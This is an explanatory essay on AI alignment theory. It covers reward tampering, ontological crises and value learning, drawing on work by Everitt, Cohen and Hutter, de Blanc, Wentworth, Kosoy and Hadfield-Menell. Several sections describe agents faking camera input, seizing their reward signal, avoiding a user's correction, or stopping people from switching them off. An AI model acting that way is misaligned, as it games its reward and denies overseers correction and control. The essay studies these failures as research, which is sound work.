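$$\theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the area})$$

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so θ_diamond should be +1 and θ_rock should be −1. By mistake, the values start reversed. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects the values. The grid also has a square for each value, and stepping on one switches that value between +1 and −1.

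Everitt and colleagues compare three agents. The standard agent maximises the reward it will actually receive, so it has a motive to change the function. The other two score the future with their present reward function, as Schmidhuber suggested, but they differ in how they predict their own future actions. One takes into account that a new reward function would change its behaviour. The other plans as if it would always pursue its present goal. If there is one rock and one diamond to collect, the results are:

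| Agent | What it does | Reward it receives per step | Reward the user intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both values to +1 and collects both objects | 2 | 0 |
| Guards its present goal | Avoids the user and the two value squares, and collects the rock | 1 | −1 |
| Ignores future changes of goal | Leaves the value squares alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

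The third agent collects rocks and doesn't try to avoid the user. When it steps on the user's square, its reward function changes, and it pursues diamonds from then on. In effect it is the ignorant agent from the chess example. Its indifference to changes of goal was a weakness there, because it might damage itself, but here it lets the user correct a mistake. The agent also has no incentive to seek the correction, so if the user had been standing in a far corner, it would have kept collecting rocks.

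Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams of causes and effects to find out what an agent has a motive to change. An agent can have a motive to influence its future reward function only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that function, to something it is trying to maximise. Such a chain makes the motive possible but not certain.

The conclusions about the second and third agents depend on which arrows are missing:

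- **The reward function is private.** It affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read it, the agent might change it to persuade them that it would cooperate.
- **The reward function values only states of the world.** It doesn't reward the agent for having a particular reward function later.
- **The reward function tells the agent nothing about how the world works.** Otherwise the agent might change it to see how the user reacts, and learn something useful from the reaction.

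Under all three assumptions, the second agent's only possible motive for influencing its reward function is to preserve it. The first two assumptions are enough to leave the third agent with no motive to influence the function at all, because it plans as if it would never see its future reward functions.

Which of the two is better depends on whether mistakes in the original goal or accidents are the greater danger. An agent that guards its goal protects it from a hacker or a faulty memory chip, while one that ignores changes leaves it exposed. The third agent can also undo its own work, for example by pushing rocks into the area and then clearing them out when its goal changes.

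The choice of training method may unintentionally determine whether an agent guards its goals. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that some versions of SARSA, a learning algorithm that values an action by what the agent will actually do next, may produce agents that guard their goals. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will make the best choice next, may produce agents that ignore changes to their goals.

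### Tampering with its input

In the second version of the grid, the reward function is correct and never changes, but its only input is what the agent's camera shows. It counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. The camera's view spans four squares, and by stepping on a special square the agent can add a fake diamond to the image, like a small picture taped to the lens. The standard agent puts fake diamonds over all four squares in the image and walks to the goal area.

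Scoring the future with the present reward function doesn't help, because that function gives maximum reward to an image of four diamonds. Ring and Orseau found the same gap in the Gödel machine. If the agent also uses the camera to navigate, it has some reason to keep the image informative, but it loses that reason if the reward function has a separate camera.

One solution is to make the reward depend on everything the agent has done. In this grid, the agent could get reward only if it takes one step up and one step right, pushing the diamond into place, and then stops. Such a reward function exists for any task that some fixed policy performs reliably. But whoever wrote it would already have to know the right policy, and could program the agent to follow that policy directly.

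Belief-based rewards, which develop Hibbard's proposal, are more practical. An agent that plans with a model keeps a summary of what it has learned, called its belief state, which could be a list of probabilities for where each diamond is. The reward function uses the belief state instead of the camera image. Suppose the agent covers its lens with four fake diamonds, but its belief state still gives only a 2% chance that the real diamond is in the goal area. A function that counts diamonds in the image would return 4, while one that counts expected diamonds in the belief state would return 0.02.

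For this to work, the agent's beliefs have to stay accurate while its camera is misleading. In the grid, the camera is clear at the start and becomes clear again if the agent adds a fifth fake diamond. The agent trains its model to predict future images, so the model has to track the real diamond to predict what the camera will show once it clears. If no future observation could reveal the diamond's position, training would not push the model to represent it.

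The reward function also has to match the way the belief state is encoded. A belief state of (0.9, 0.1) might mean a 90% chance that the diamond is in the goal area. If further training reversed the order of the two numbers, the same state would mean a 10% chance, and the reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that guards its present goal may therefore try to prevent changes to its predictive model, even ones that would improve it, while an agent that ignores future changes has no motive to do so.

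Everitt and colleagues argue that belief states are interpretable at least in principle, because the agent has no motive to scramble them. But reading what a trained network represents about a diamond is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which remains unsolved. Belief-based rewards remove the motive to fool the camera, but they require a reward function that can find the diamond in the agent's model.

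### Do advanced agents seek their reward?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would work out this kind of tampering for itself. Suppose people send a robot a large reward whenever a diamond is safe, and leave it to find out what the reward is for. Its data fit two hypotheses:

- The robot gets rewards for keeping the diamond safe.
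- The robot gets rewards for bringing about the arrival of the reward signal.

As long as nobody interferes with the signal, both hypotheses predict the same rewards. Their predictions differ when the robot sends the signal to itself while the diamond is gone. If the reward arrives, the first hypothesis is false. If it doesn't arrive, the robot has only failed to send the signal, and the second hypothesis could still be true. Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute the second hypothesis, and that it gives the agent a motive to take control of its reward.

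Even an agent that finds the second hypothesis unlikely may want to test it. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per step, and tampering earns 1 if the second hypothesis is true and nothing if it is false. If the agent gives the two hypotheses equal probability, trying once is worthwhile when it has more than 4 steps left. If it gives the second hypothesis a probability of 1%, trying once is worthwhile with more than 396 steps left. But this assumes that the agent loses only one step's reward if the attempt fails. If people would switch it off after a failure, tampering would be worthwhile only if the agent gave the second hypothesis a probability above 80% or had a way to stop them.

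That last possibility is why Cohen and Hutter consider the problem so serious. In an article for The Decoder, they concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The paper discusses ways to avoid this, such as making agents short-sighted, training them to imitate people, making them averse to risk, and having them infer goals from what people do. It also discusses concerns about each. Short-sightedness might help because, as the calculation above shows, an agent that looks only a few steps ahead has little to gain from the experiment.

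Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes the starting point. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward shapes an agent during training without necessarily becoming the thing it wants. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the network's weights θ change after each action by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where π_θ(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the network chooses action *a* in situation *s*, *r* is the reward that followed, and η sets the size of the change. A positive reward makes the action more likely in similar situations. The reward determines how strong this effect is, but the formula doesn't require the network to represent reward or try to get more of it. An agent that has only ever earned reward by protecting diamonds might come to care about diamonds. If it then realised that seizing the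 reward signal would make it stop caring about them, it could decline for the same reason as the realistic chess player.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, makes a similar point about people. Someone can know that a drug would be intensely pleasurable and still not crave it, because they have never taken it and judge the idea of taking it by what they already care about. After taking it, they may judge differently. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to have some desire for reward, but he doubts that this desire would usually override everything else.

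Some of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "reinforcement learning agent". Everitt and colleagues use the term for any agent that maximises a reward signal. Turner is talking about networks trained with reward, which may or may not turn out to maximise it. AIXI maximises reward by definition, so Turner's reply doesn't apply to it or to Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent.

Turner seems right that the training method alone doesn't imply that a trained network will seek reward, but it might still learn to in practice. If an agent tampers with its reward by chance during training, the training formula makes it more likely to tamper again. An agent that understands how its training works might also learn to plan for reward, if that earns more than caring about diamonds does. Even an agent that doesn't seek reward may not want what its designers intended.

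### The cost of guarding a goal

An agent that judges the future by its present goal also protects any mistakes in that goal. For example, the present reward function of the rock collector in the grid gives 1 point per step for a rock in the goal area and −1 for a diamond. With 100 steps left, the agent expects 100 points if it keeps collecting rocks, and −100 if the user corrects it and it collects a diamond instead. It would therefore accept any loss below 200 points to avoid the user, even though its sensors are accurate and it knows what the user wants.

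The 2016 paper by Everitt and colleagues lists this and two other drawbacks of realistic agents. If designers build an agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people value, the agent will have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning, because its future goals would otherwise differ from its present ones. Designers may also make an agent explore by trying random actions, so that it doesn't get stuck with a false model of the world. These actions usually lower its expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove the part of its program that produces them.

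If an agent ignores future changes to its goal, it has no motive to resist correction, but its goal is left open to accidents and attacks. The agent could instead treat its reward as evidence about an intended goal that it doesn't yet know, which gives it a reason to listen to the user. Without a change like one of these, better foresight makes the problem worse, because an agent that can predict a correction has more time to prevent it.

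## What happens to a goal when the agent's picture of the world changes?

Even an agent that protects its goal from all tampering can lose it by learning something new. If the goal refers to things in the agent's model, a better model may leave those things out. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the kinds of objects and states that a model uses to describe the world.

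### Diamonds after nuclear physics

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference website about AI alignment, works through the case of an agent told to make diamonds. Suppose its programmers know about atoms but not about what is inside them. In the agent's model, every atom is a basic object with a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it bonds with. The programmers write the goal as

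$$U = \text{number of type-6 objects that bond with exactly four other type-6 objects}$$

The agent then discovers nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, and none of them has a type number, so *U* has nothing to count. A person would probably decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports no known general formula for it.

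Keeping the old model doesn't help. Suppose the agent is a version of AIXI that considers only worlds made of indivisible atoms. Its simplest explanation for the results of nuclear experiments is that a huge computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating nuclear physics and sending the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the world outside that computer, so its behavior in our world is hard to predict. It would behave exactly like an agent that accepted nuclear physics but cared only about diamonds made of indivisible carbon atoms.

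A goal defined on observations would avoid the crisis, because the agent's sensors stay the same when its theory of the world changes. But the agent would again have a motive to fake those observations.

Even the obvious translation doesn't settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same bonds. The old model didn't distinguish the two, so the old goal doesn't determine the answer, and neither does physics. The agent could ask its programmers, but only if it can still identify them. If its definition of a programmer also mentions carbon atoms, that definition has the same problem.

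New physics can cause this problem, but according to Arbital, an agent will probably meet it much earlier, when it finds a more efficient way to represent the things it already knows about.

### Translating a utility function

De Blanc proposes a procedure for two models that have the same actions and observations, each with a finite number of hidden states. In each step the agent takes an action *x*, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation. A table *T*^x gives the probabilities of moving between states after action *x*, and a table *A* gives the probabilities of the observations in each new state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 marks the new one.

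The procedure looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. If φ_ij is the probability that new state *j* stands for old state *i*, the utility of the new state is

$$U_1(j) = \sum_i \phi_{ij}\,U_0(i)$$

The map should depend only on how the models work, and not on the names of their states. If the models were the same apart from those names, φ should match them up exactly. The procedure therefore searches for the map that comes closest to an exact match:

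1. Add a second map from old states to new ones, written φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.
2. Translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back. Compare this with the new model's own prediction.
3. Do the same in the other direction.
4. Compare the observations that each model predicts with those the other model predicts after translation.
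5. Measure each mismatch with the KL divergence, add them all up, and adjust both maps until the total stops falling.

In symbols, the total is

$$\sum_x \Big[D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x\phi^{-1})\Big] + D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi) + D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

The one numerical example is a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells, and it can step left or right. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best map from 10 runs of the search. The last column shows what the same map would do to a different goal, standing in the second cell from the left:

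| New cell | Old cell it stands for | Utility if the goal was old cell 4 | Utility if the goal was old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. But the old right end was also three steps from the left end, and in the new corridor that is cell 4, one step short of the right end. De Blanc admits that stopping there wouldn't be absurd. The procedure sends the agent to the end because its sensors can recognise that cell.

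The result for the other goal looks more arbitrary, because the agent gets about half credit for standing in the middle, although nothing about the corridor makes the middle cell half of the old second cell. The search also found several maps that no small adjustment could improve, so the translated goal can depend on where the search started. And because φ doesn't depend on the states' names, it can't distinguish states that play the same role. If the old model had two vaults that looked alike and responded alike to every action, the procedure could swap them, even if only one held a diamond.

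De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is far too slow for large models. To use it for diamonds, someone would need a table of every state in the atomic model and another for the nuclear model. The corridor example shows that a goal can survive a change of model, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will.

### The pointers problem

The old and new models can also belong to different agents. A person may want an AI system to pursue a goal that makes sense in the person's model, while the system has a better model of its own. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, describes the person as an ideal Bayesian agent whose model *M* is a causal graph. Each node is a variable and each arrow leads from a cause to an effect. The person chooses the action *a* that maximises

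$$\mathbb{E}_M\big[u(X) \mid \mathrm{do}(a)\big]$$

where *X* stands for the variables in the graph and do(*a*) means that the person takes the action, as opposed to learning that it happened.

Most of these variables are latent, meaning the agent doesn't observe them directly. Suppose a collector believes in indivisible atoms and wants real diamonds. In the collector's graph, arrows lead from atoms to "diamond" and from "diamond" to the sparkle in a photograph. The collector sees only the sparkle, but the utility function depends on "diamond". The collector wants more than to believe that the stones are real.

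The graph can contain variables that the collector never calculates. A computer can store an infinite list in finite memory by keeping a rule that produces each item on request, and Wentworth suggests that people's models work similarly. Someone can therefore care about people they will never meet or think about. To make a choice, they only need to know how it would change their utility, not the total.

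The pointers problem is to find out what, if anything, such variables correspond to in the world or in another model. Some correspond to nothing. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a helpful system should do. The system may make bad predictions if it adopts the person's model, but if it uses its own, the person's utility function may have no inputs.

Several familiar remedies fail in this setting. One is to show the collector pictures of possible worlds and ask for a ranking. The ranking depends on E_M[*u* | pictures], the collector's estimate of utility after seeing the pictures, and good fakes raise that estimate as much as real diamonds do. In Wentworth's example, a system shows people worlds with and without a genocide. People give lower rankings to the few worlds where mass graves appear in the news, so the system learns that they prefer genocides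 nobody reports.

The collector could instead rank the system's actions, so there would be no pictures to fake. An ideal reasoner with an accurate model could do this, but a real person can't foresee all the consequences, their model may predict them wrongly, and some actions can't be described in it. For example, a collector who believes atoms are indivisible can't represent an offer to replace ordinary carbon with carbon-14.

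Learning from the collector's behaviour has a different weakness. Suppose utility is the sum of a part that depends on diamonds, *D*, and a part that depends on the happiness of distant strangers, *H*, which the collector can't affect. The value of an action is then

$$\mathbb{E}_M[u_1(D)\mid \mathrm{do}(a)] + \mathbb{E}_M[u_2(H)]$$

The second term is the same for every action, so the collector would make the same choices whether they cared deeply about the strangers or not at all. Behaviour also reflects only the collector's estimates of *D*, so it can't show what they would want if those estimates were wrong.

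Finally, the designers could improve the system's own model. This doesn't help either, because the utility function takes its inputs from the collector's model, which the designers don't get to choose.

### Do people have a single model to translate?

Unlike this ideal agent, real people use many partial models, and the goals we attribute to them depend on how we describe their behaviour. If no description is uniquely correct, there may be no single set of values for a system to find.

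This objection weakens the demand for one correct translation, since several might be acceptable, as with carbon-14. But it doesn't remove the problem. If someone has three sets of values, each still depends on latent variables, and the system has to connect all three to its own model. We can also describe a robot with a programmed utility function in many ways, such as circuits or code, and it is still clear which function the programmers wrote.

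A review posted below *The Pointers Problem* makes a more constructive point, that people keep learning, so their model is better seen as a prior over many models. It proposes to define the utility function on one loose model that leaves most details open, using credal sets. Every hypothesis in the prior then comes with a map ι from its own states to those of the loose model. If *r* is the reward function on the loose model, a state *s* in any hypothesis has the reward

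$$r(\iota(s))$$

For the diamond maker, the loose model could specify that carbon forms bonds without specifying what carbon is. The nuclear hypothesis would then include a map from nuclei with six protons to "carbon". Because this translation would be there from the start, the agent could switch to nuclear physics without a crisis.

The goal therefore survives a change of theory if the new theory fits the loose model and already has a map. The loose model can never change. If the agent discovered that nothing in the world behaved even roughly like carbon, no hypothesis in its prior would describe that world.

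### Goals at a higher level

People seem to keep their goals through most changes in their understanding of physics. Jewellers still wanted diamonds after physicists discovered the nucleus. Demski and Garrabrant explain this by saying that everything people value exists only in high-level models, which describe things like tables and chairs. Since these values aren't defined in terms of particles, they can survive even a radical change in what we know about particles.

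An agent could do the same with a model that has several levels. Arbital gives the example of an agent that thinks about wings when it designs an aeroplane, atoms when it does chemistry and nuclei when it does nuclear engineering. A diamond maker of this kind could define a diamond by its hardness and how it bends light. That definition wouldn't change if the agent replaced indivisible atoms with nuclei in its model.

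There is no good theory of how an agent with models at different levels should reason. Demski and Garrabrant point out that these models don't match perfectly and may contradict each other. Sometimes this is harmless, because the high-level model is only an approximation. At other times, one of the models is seriously wrong, and the agent has to decide which case it is in.

The goal also stays stable only while the agent's picture of the world changes at a lower level than the concepts the goal uses. Suppose the agent finds that the stones it called diamonds are two different substances that are equally hard and bend light equally. The high-level concept itself then has to change, and Demski and Garrabrant leave open what should happen to the agent's values. High-level models are therefore an informal explanation of when goals survive.

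### Natural latents

Some concepts seem likely to appear in any good model. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of trees, which grow in many places. Examining one tree tells you something about the others, so even an alien with a very different model would have reason to notice the pattern. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem about when one agent's latent variable must be a function of another's.

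Suppose someone cuts a stone in half and sends the halves to two laboratories, whose reports are *X*₁ and *X*₂. Alice believes in indivisible atoms and her latent variable Λ_A is the material, diamond or glass. Bob knows nuclear physics, and his latent variable Λ_B describes the stone in terms of nuclei and electrons. The theorem has three conditions:

- **Agreement.** Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to every pair of reports.
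- **Mediation.** Each agent's latent variable explains everything that connects the reports. Once it is known, one report gives no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy.** Either report alone is enough to determine Alice's latent variable.

Alice's variable is then called a natural latent, and Bob's variable determines it. By mediation, the two reports are independent given any value of Λ_B. By redundancy, Alice can read the material from either report and always gets the same answer. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so the value of Λ_B must fix the material. Even if Bob has no word for "diamond", his description of the stone determines whether it is one.

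Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use the first report, *X*₁, as his latent variable, since once he knows *X*₁, learning it again adds nothing about *X*₂. To guarantee a translation in this case, *X*₁ must determine Alice's variable. Bob could also use *X*₂, so *X*₂ must determine it too. So under the first two conditions, Alice can be sure of a translation, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

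The result also holds approximately. If the reports still share at most ε_med bits of information once Λ_B is known, and each report leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ_A, then

$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

The left side is the average uncertainty about Alice's variable for someone who knows Bob's.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate this for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol tosses it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same for another 1,000 tosses. The bias mediates perfectly between the two batches. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, so the bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits.

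Redundancy can hold very well on average and still fail in the situations that matter most. An average error of 0.12 bits could mean a little uncertainty in every case, or no information at all about a yes-or-no question in 12% of cases. For example, a camera and a scale may both show whether a diamond is in a vault, which makes the information about its presence redundant. But if a thief spoofs the camera, its image no longer shows whether the diamond is there.

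Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one requires that some feature can be read from each of two parts of the world, and that the parts are independent once that feature is known. Wentworth and Lorell expect temperature to come close. You can measure the temperature of a gas in equilibrium from any sizeable region, and once you know it, the detailed states of distant regions are nearly independent.

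Agreement is the hardest condition to meet in an ontological crisis, because agents usually adopt a new theory when it makes different predictions from the old one. Alice and Bob can disagree about radioactive decay elsewhere, but they must agree exactly about the two reports. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows by counterexample that agents whose predictions almost agree need not have natural latents with almost the same content. The paper also constructs a latent variable by resampling each part of the world given the others, and this construction handles the counterexample.

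The theory of that construction is still changing. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Lorell (2025) reports that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that an earlier theorem about it was wrong, and proves a replacement that uses a different measure of error.

The main theorem gives the clearest account so far of when a goal can survive. If a scientist's concept is a natural latent over two parts of the world, then any later theory that makes the same predictions about those parts, and explains how they are connected, will contain that concept. But the theorem shows only that a translation exists, so the agents still have to find it, and what someone cares about may not be a natural latent.

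### Value in computations

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel try to avoid translating goals by defining value over the computations that the universe runs, since a program is the same whatever the universe is made of. They are wary of giving each hypothesis a map from physical states to the things that have value, because such maps make some strange hypotheses too simple. With a ready-made definition of a paperclip, for instance, it takes few extra words to say that a constant of nature doubles when all paperclips are red.

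Roughly, the universe runs a computation if something physical depends on the answer. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) uses the example of 7 × 9. If nobody had ever multiplied these numbers, in their head or on a calculator, and nobody had ever arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid, nothing in the universe would depend on the answer.

Each hypothesis combines beliefs about physics with beliefs about what programs output, and the agent uses a procedure called the bridge transform to infer which programs are running. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and the agent doesn't assign probabilities to the two outputs. According to its hypothesis, a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1, and with probability 0.2 if it is 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the probability that the program isn't running is at most 30%. If the lamp were equally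 likely to be on in both cases, the agent would have no evidence that the program was running.

The diamond maker's designers choose a theory in which "diamond" has a clear meaning, such as the theory of indivisible atoms. They treat that theory as a program that turns a starting arrangement of atoms into a history. The agent's score depends on the number of diamonds in the best history that the universe computes. When the agent adopts nuclear physics, its goal doesn't change. It only has to work out whether a universe governed by nuclear physics carries out the atomic program's calculations.

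The universe may turn out not to fit the theory the designers used to define the goal. Carbon-14 decays into nitrogen, for example, which a theory of unchanging atoms rules out. The designers can leave such events open with credal sets, but Kosoy and Appel don't yet know how to handle a theory that involves chance. They also note that defining a diamond by its chemical properties or by its molecular structure may give the same result in our universe and different results in another, so someone still has to choose between the definitions. The approach shows that a goal can keep its meaning when the theory changes, but whether the agent can still achieve it depends on whether the universe described by the new theory runs the right programs.

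The definition may also be too broad. A computer that simulated a world full of diamonds in enough detail would run the same calculations, so it seems the agent could succeed without making a single real diamond. Some people would accept that a simulated mind is a real one, but few would say the same of diamonds.

### The monotonicity principle

In the original version of the theory, an agent can be sure that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the world could still reveal it. As a result, a goal only makes sense if running more programs never makes things worse by its standard, a rule Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. For example, an agent could have the goal of making diamonds, but not of preventing them.

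The consequences are stranger for goals about lives. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never do harm, however miserable the copy is. For an agent that cares about others, no world can be worse than one in which everything that matters has been destroyed. Yet many people think that a world of constant suffering would be worse than an empty one. Kosoy and Appel agree that this preference seems coherent, and suggest four possible responses, starting with the one they find most plausible:

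1. Perfect physicalists would obey the principle, but people aren't perfect physicalists.
2. Something is wrong with the mathematics.
3. No agent can be certain what follows death. If it gives some probability to an afterlife, it can rank death above the worst outcome.
4. The principle is correct, and we should accept its consequences.

Ogren follows the second response and presents a new bridge transform, with mathematics by Kosoy. This transform keeps only the accounts of the world in which as few programs are running as the hypothesis allows. An agent can then believe that a program isn't running, and have goals that the principle ruled out.

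The drawback of the repair is that narrowing the agent's beliefs can now add possibilities that were previously excluded. Suppose a program has two possible outputs and the agent has no idea how they relate to physics. The new transform implies that the program isn't running. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 1, the transform implies that the program is running. The original transform allowed for that possibility from the beginning.

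Neither version has a theory of learning yet. Ogren calls this the biggest remaining gap, since there are no regret bounds showing that such an agent would learn which programs its universe runs. A diamond maker built this way would have a goal that still made sense after the discovery of the nucleus, but there would be no guarantee that it would learn enough to pursue that goal.

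## What does it take to serve the goal behind the written specification?

A goal can keep its meaning through every change of theory and still be the wrong goal. In the grid that Everitt and colleagues used to study reward tampering, the agent that protected its reward function collected rocks for a user who wanted diamonds. It could have avoided this by treating what its designers wrote as evidence about a goal outside itself, just as it treats a sensor reading as evidence about the world.

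### A goal the agent can be wrong about

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, called this idea external reference semantics. It starts from how agents handle subgoals. A driver who takes a road because it leads home will drop that road on hearing that it is closed, and has no reason to avoid the traffic report. Final goals usually work differently, because an agent that is certain of them has a reason to stop its programmers from changing them. An agent that was uncertain about its final goals would have the same reason to listen to its programmers as the driver has to listen to the traffic report.

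Yudkowsky distinguishes three ways in which an agent could think about what it is trying to achieve:

- **"Whatever my memory stores as my goal."** The agent can succeed by storing something easier.
- **"This description."** The agent won't replace the description, but it will also resist anyone who tries to improve it.
- **"Something outside me, which this description approximates."** Replacing the description wouldn't change the thing it describes, so the agent gains nothing by it, and a correction from the programmers is useful information.

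Uncertainty about whether the description of the goal is right makes little difference to most decisions, because it lowers the score of nearly every plan by the same factor. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of achieving the real goal. The uncertainty matters when an action affects what the agent can still learn. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an agent has a 90% chance of choosing correctly if it asks its programmers and a 50% chance if it doesn't, so it can see that asking is better before it knows what the answer will be.

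In another example, an agent is 90% sure that a plan is good. Its programmers object to 90% of bad plans and to only one good plan in 10,000, so a single objection makes the agent 99.9% sure that the plan is bad. They stay silent about 20% of good plans and 9% of bad ones. Silence therefore raises the agent's confidence that the plan is good from 90% to 95%, which would be a mistake if nobody had looked at the plan.

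Yudkowsky warns that attaching probabilities to goals isn't enough. If the probabilities get their meaning only from the signals that raise and lower them, the agent in effect pursues the signals.

### Dewey's value learner

*Learning What to Value*, in which Daniel Dewey criticised reward maximisation, also proposed an agent that learns its utility function. In symbols, it chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid h_t, a)\,\sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

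Here *h_t* is the history so far, and *h* is a complete history of actions and observations that could follow from action *a*. *U* is a candidate utility function, and *P*(*U*|*h*) is the probability that it is the right one, given *h*. The agent scores each possible future by averaging the candidate utilities, weighted by these probabilities, and then averages these scores over the possible futures.

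*value learners and wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to a customer's workplace or home. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the customer wants it at work, a correct delivery is worth 1, and calling to ask reduces the value by 0.05. Flying straight to the workplace has an expected value of 0.6, while calling first has an expected value of 0.95. Calling is better because *P*(*U*|*h*) depends on the customer's answer, which is part of the future history. If the drone judged every future by its present probabilities, it would value a delivery to the workplace at 0.6 whatever the customer said, so it would never call.

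Dewey's agent judges the future by later beliefs about the goal, but it gains nothing by editing its memory. The designers fix the rule *P*(*U*|*h*) in advance, and the agent applies it to the predicted history whatever happens to its hardware. The hedonistic chess player, by contrast, rewrote its goal because it judged the future by whatever goal it would have at the time. Dewey's agent can still influence which evidence the history contains, which is a serious weakness.

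The formula also does not specify what the rule should be. Wyeth and Hutter extended AIXI in 2025 to a wider class of utility functions over histories. This gives such agents a firmer mathematical basis, but a designer still has to supply the probabilities that connect histories to goals.

### Inverse reward design

The designer's reward function is one source of evidence about the goal behind it. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) compare interpreting a reward function to understanding ordinary speech. Someone who says some of the apples are red usually means not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Similarly, a designer chooses a reward function with certain situations in mind, and the agent should interpret it in light of those situations.

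Let *w* be the weights that the designer really puts on features such as grass or dirt, and *w̃* the weights in the written reward function. The method assumes that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\Big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[w^{\top}\phi(\xi)\,\big|\,\tilde w, \tilde M\big]\Big)$$

where *M̃* is the environment the designer had in mind, ξ is a path that the robot takes there when it follows *w̃*, and φ(ξ) counts the features along that path. A designer is therefore more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour in *M̃* that is good by the designer's real standards. A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible *w*.

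In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer never thinks of lava, and *M̃* contains none. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in *M̃*, so the written reward function is no evidence of how the designer would want the robot to treat lava. The robot should realise this when it first meets lava.

This uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, its average value is 0, and a robot that maximises average reward will take a shortcut across it. Dewey's formula has the same problem when the agent can't learn more, because averaging over utility functions is the same as using their average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst case in a sample of likely weights. The robot then treats lava as worth −10 and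 walks around it, much like a maximin agent.

The experiments used grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often walked into the lava, while the cautious robot largely avoided it. The cautious approach also worked when the robot had no lava detector and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. In another test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, although the two had always agreed in training. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

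The results were worse when the robot first labeled each square as grass, dirt or target and the reward depended on the label. The robot then had a fair chance of labeling at least one lava square as a target.

The robot's caution also makes it avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Its choices depend on what counts as zero, because "worst case" means little without a reference point. If the designers describe a situation so that one option always scores zero, the robot picks that option unless another is better under every weight in the sample. In the experiments, average behaviour on the training map worked best as the reference point, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training map.

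The prior also has to include something close to the designer's real goal. The original method considers only weighted sums of features. If the features were the colours of the squares, probably no weighted sum of them would describe what the designer wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any class of reward functions for which the agent has a prior and can approximate the posterior. This makes it easier to include the right goal but doesn't guarantee that the prior will include it.

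### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

People can also show what they want by their actions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, usually assuming the person is trying to do the task as well as possible. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two problems with using this method to build a helpful robot. First, a robot that copied the reward function of someone who wants coffee would want coffee for itself. Second, making coffee as fast as possible is a poor way to teach a robot to make it.

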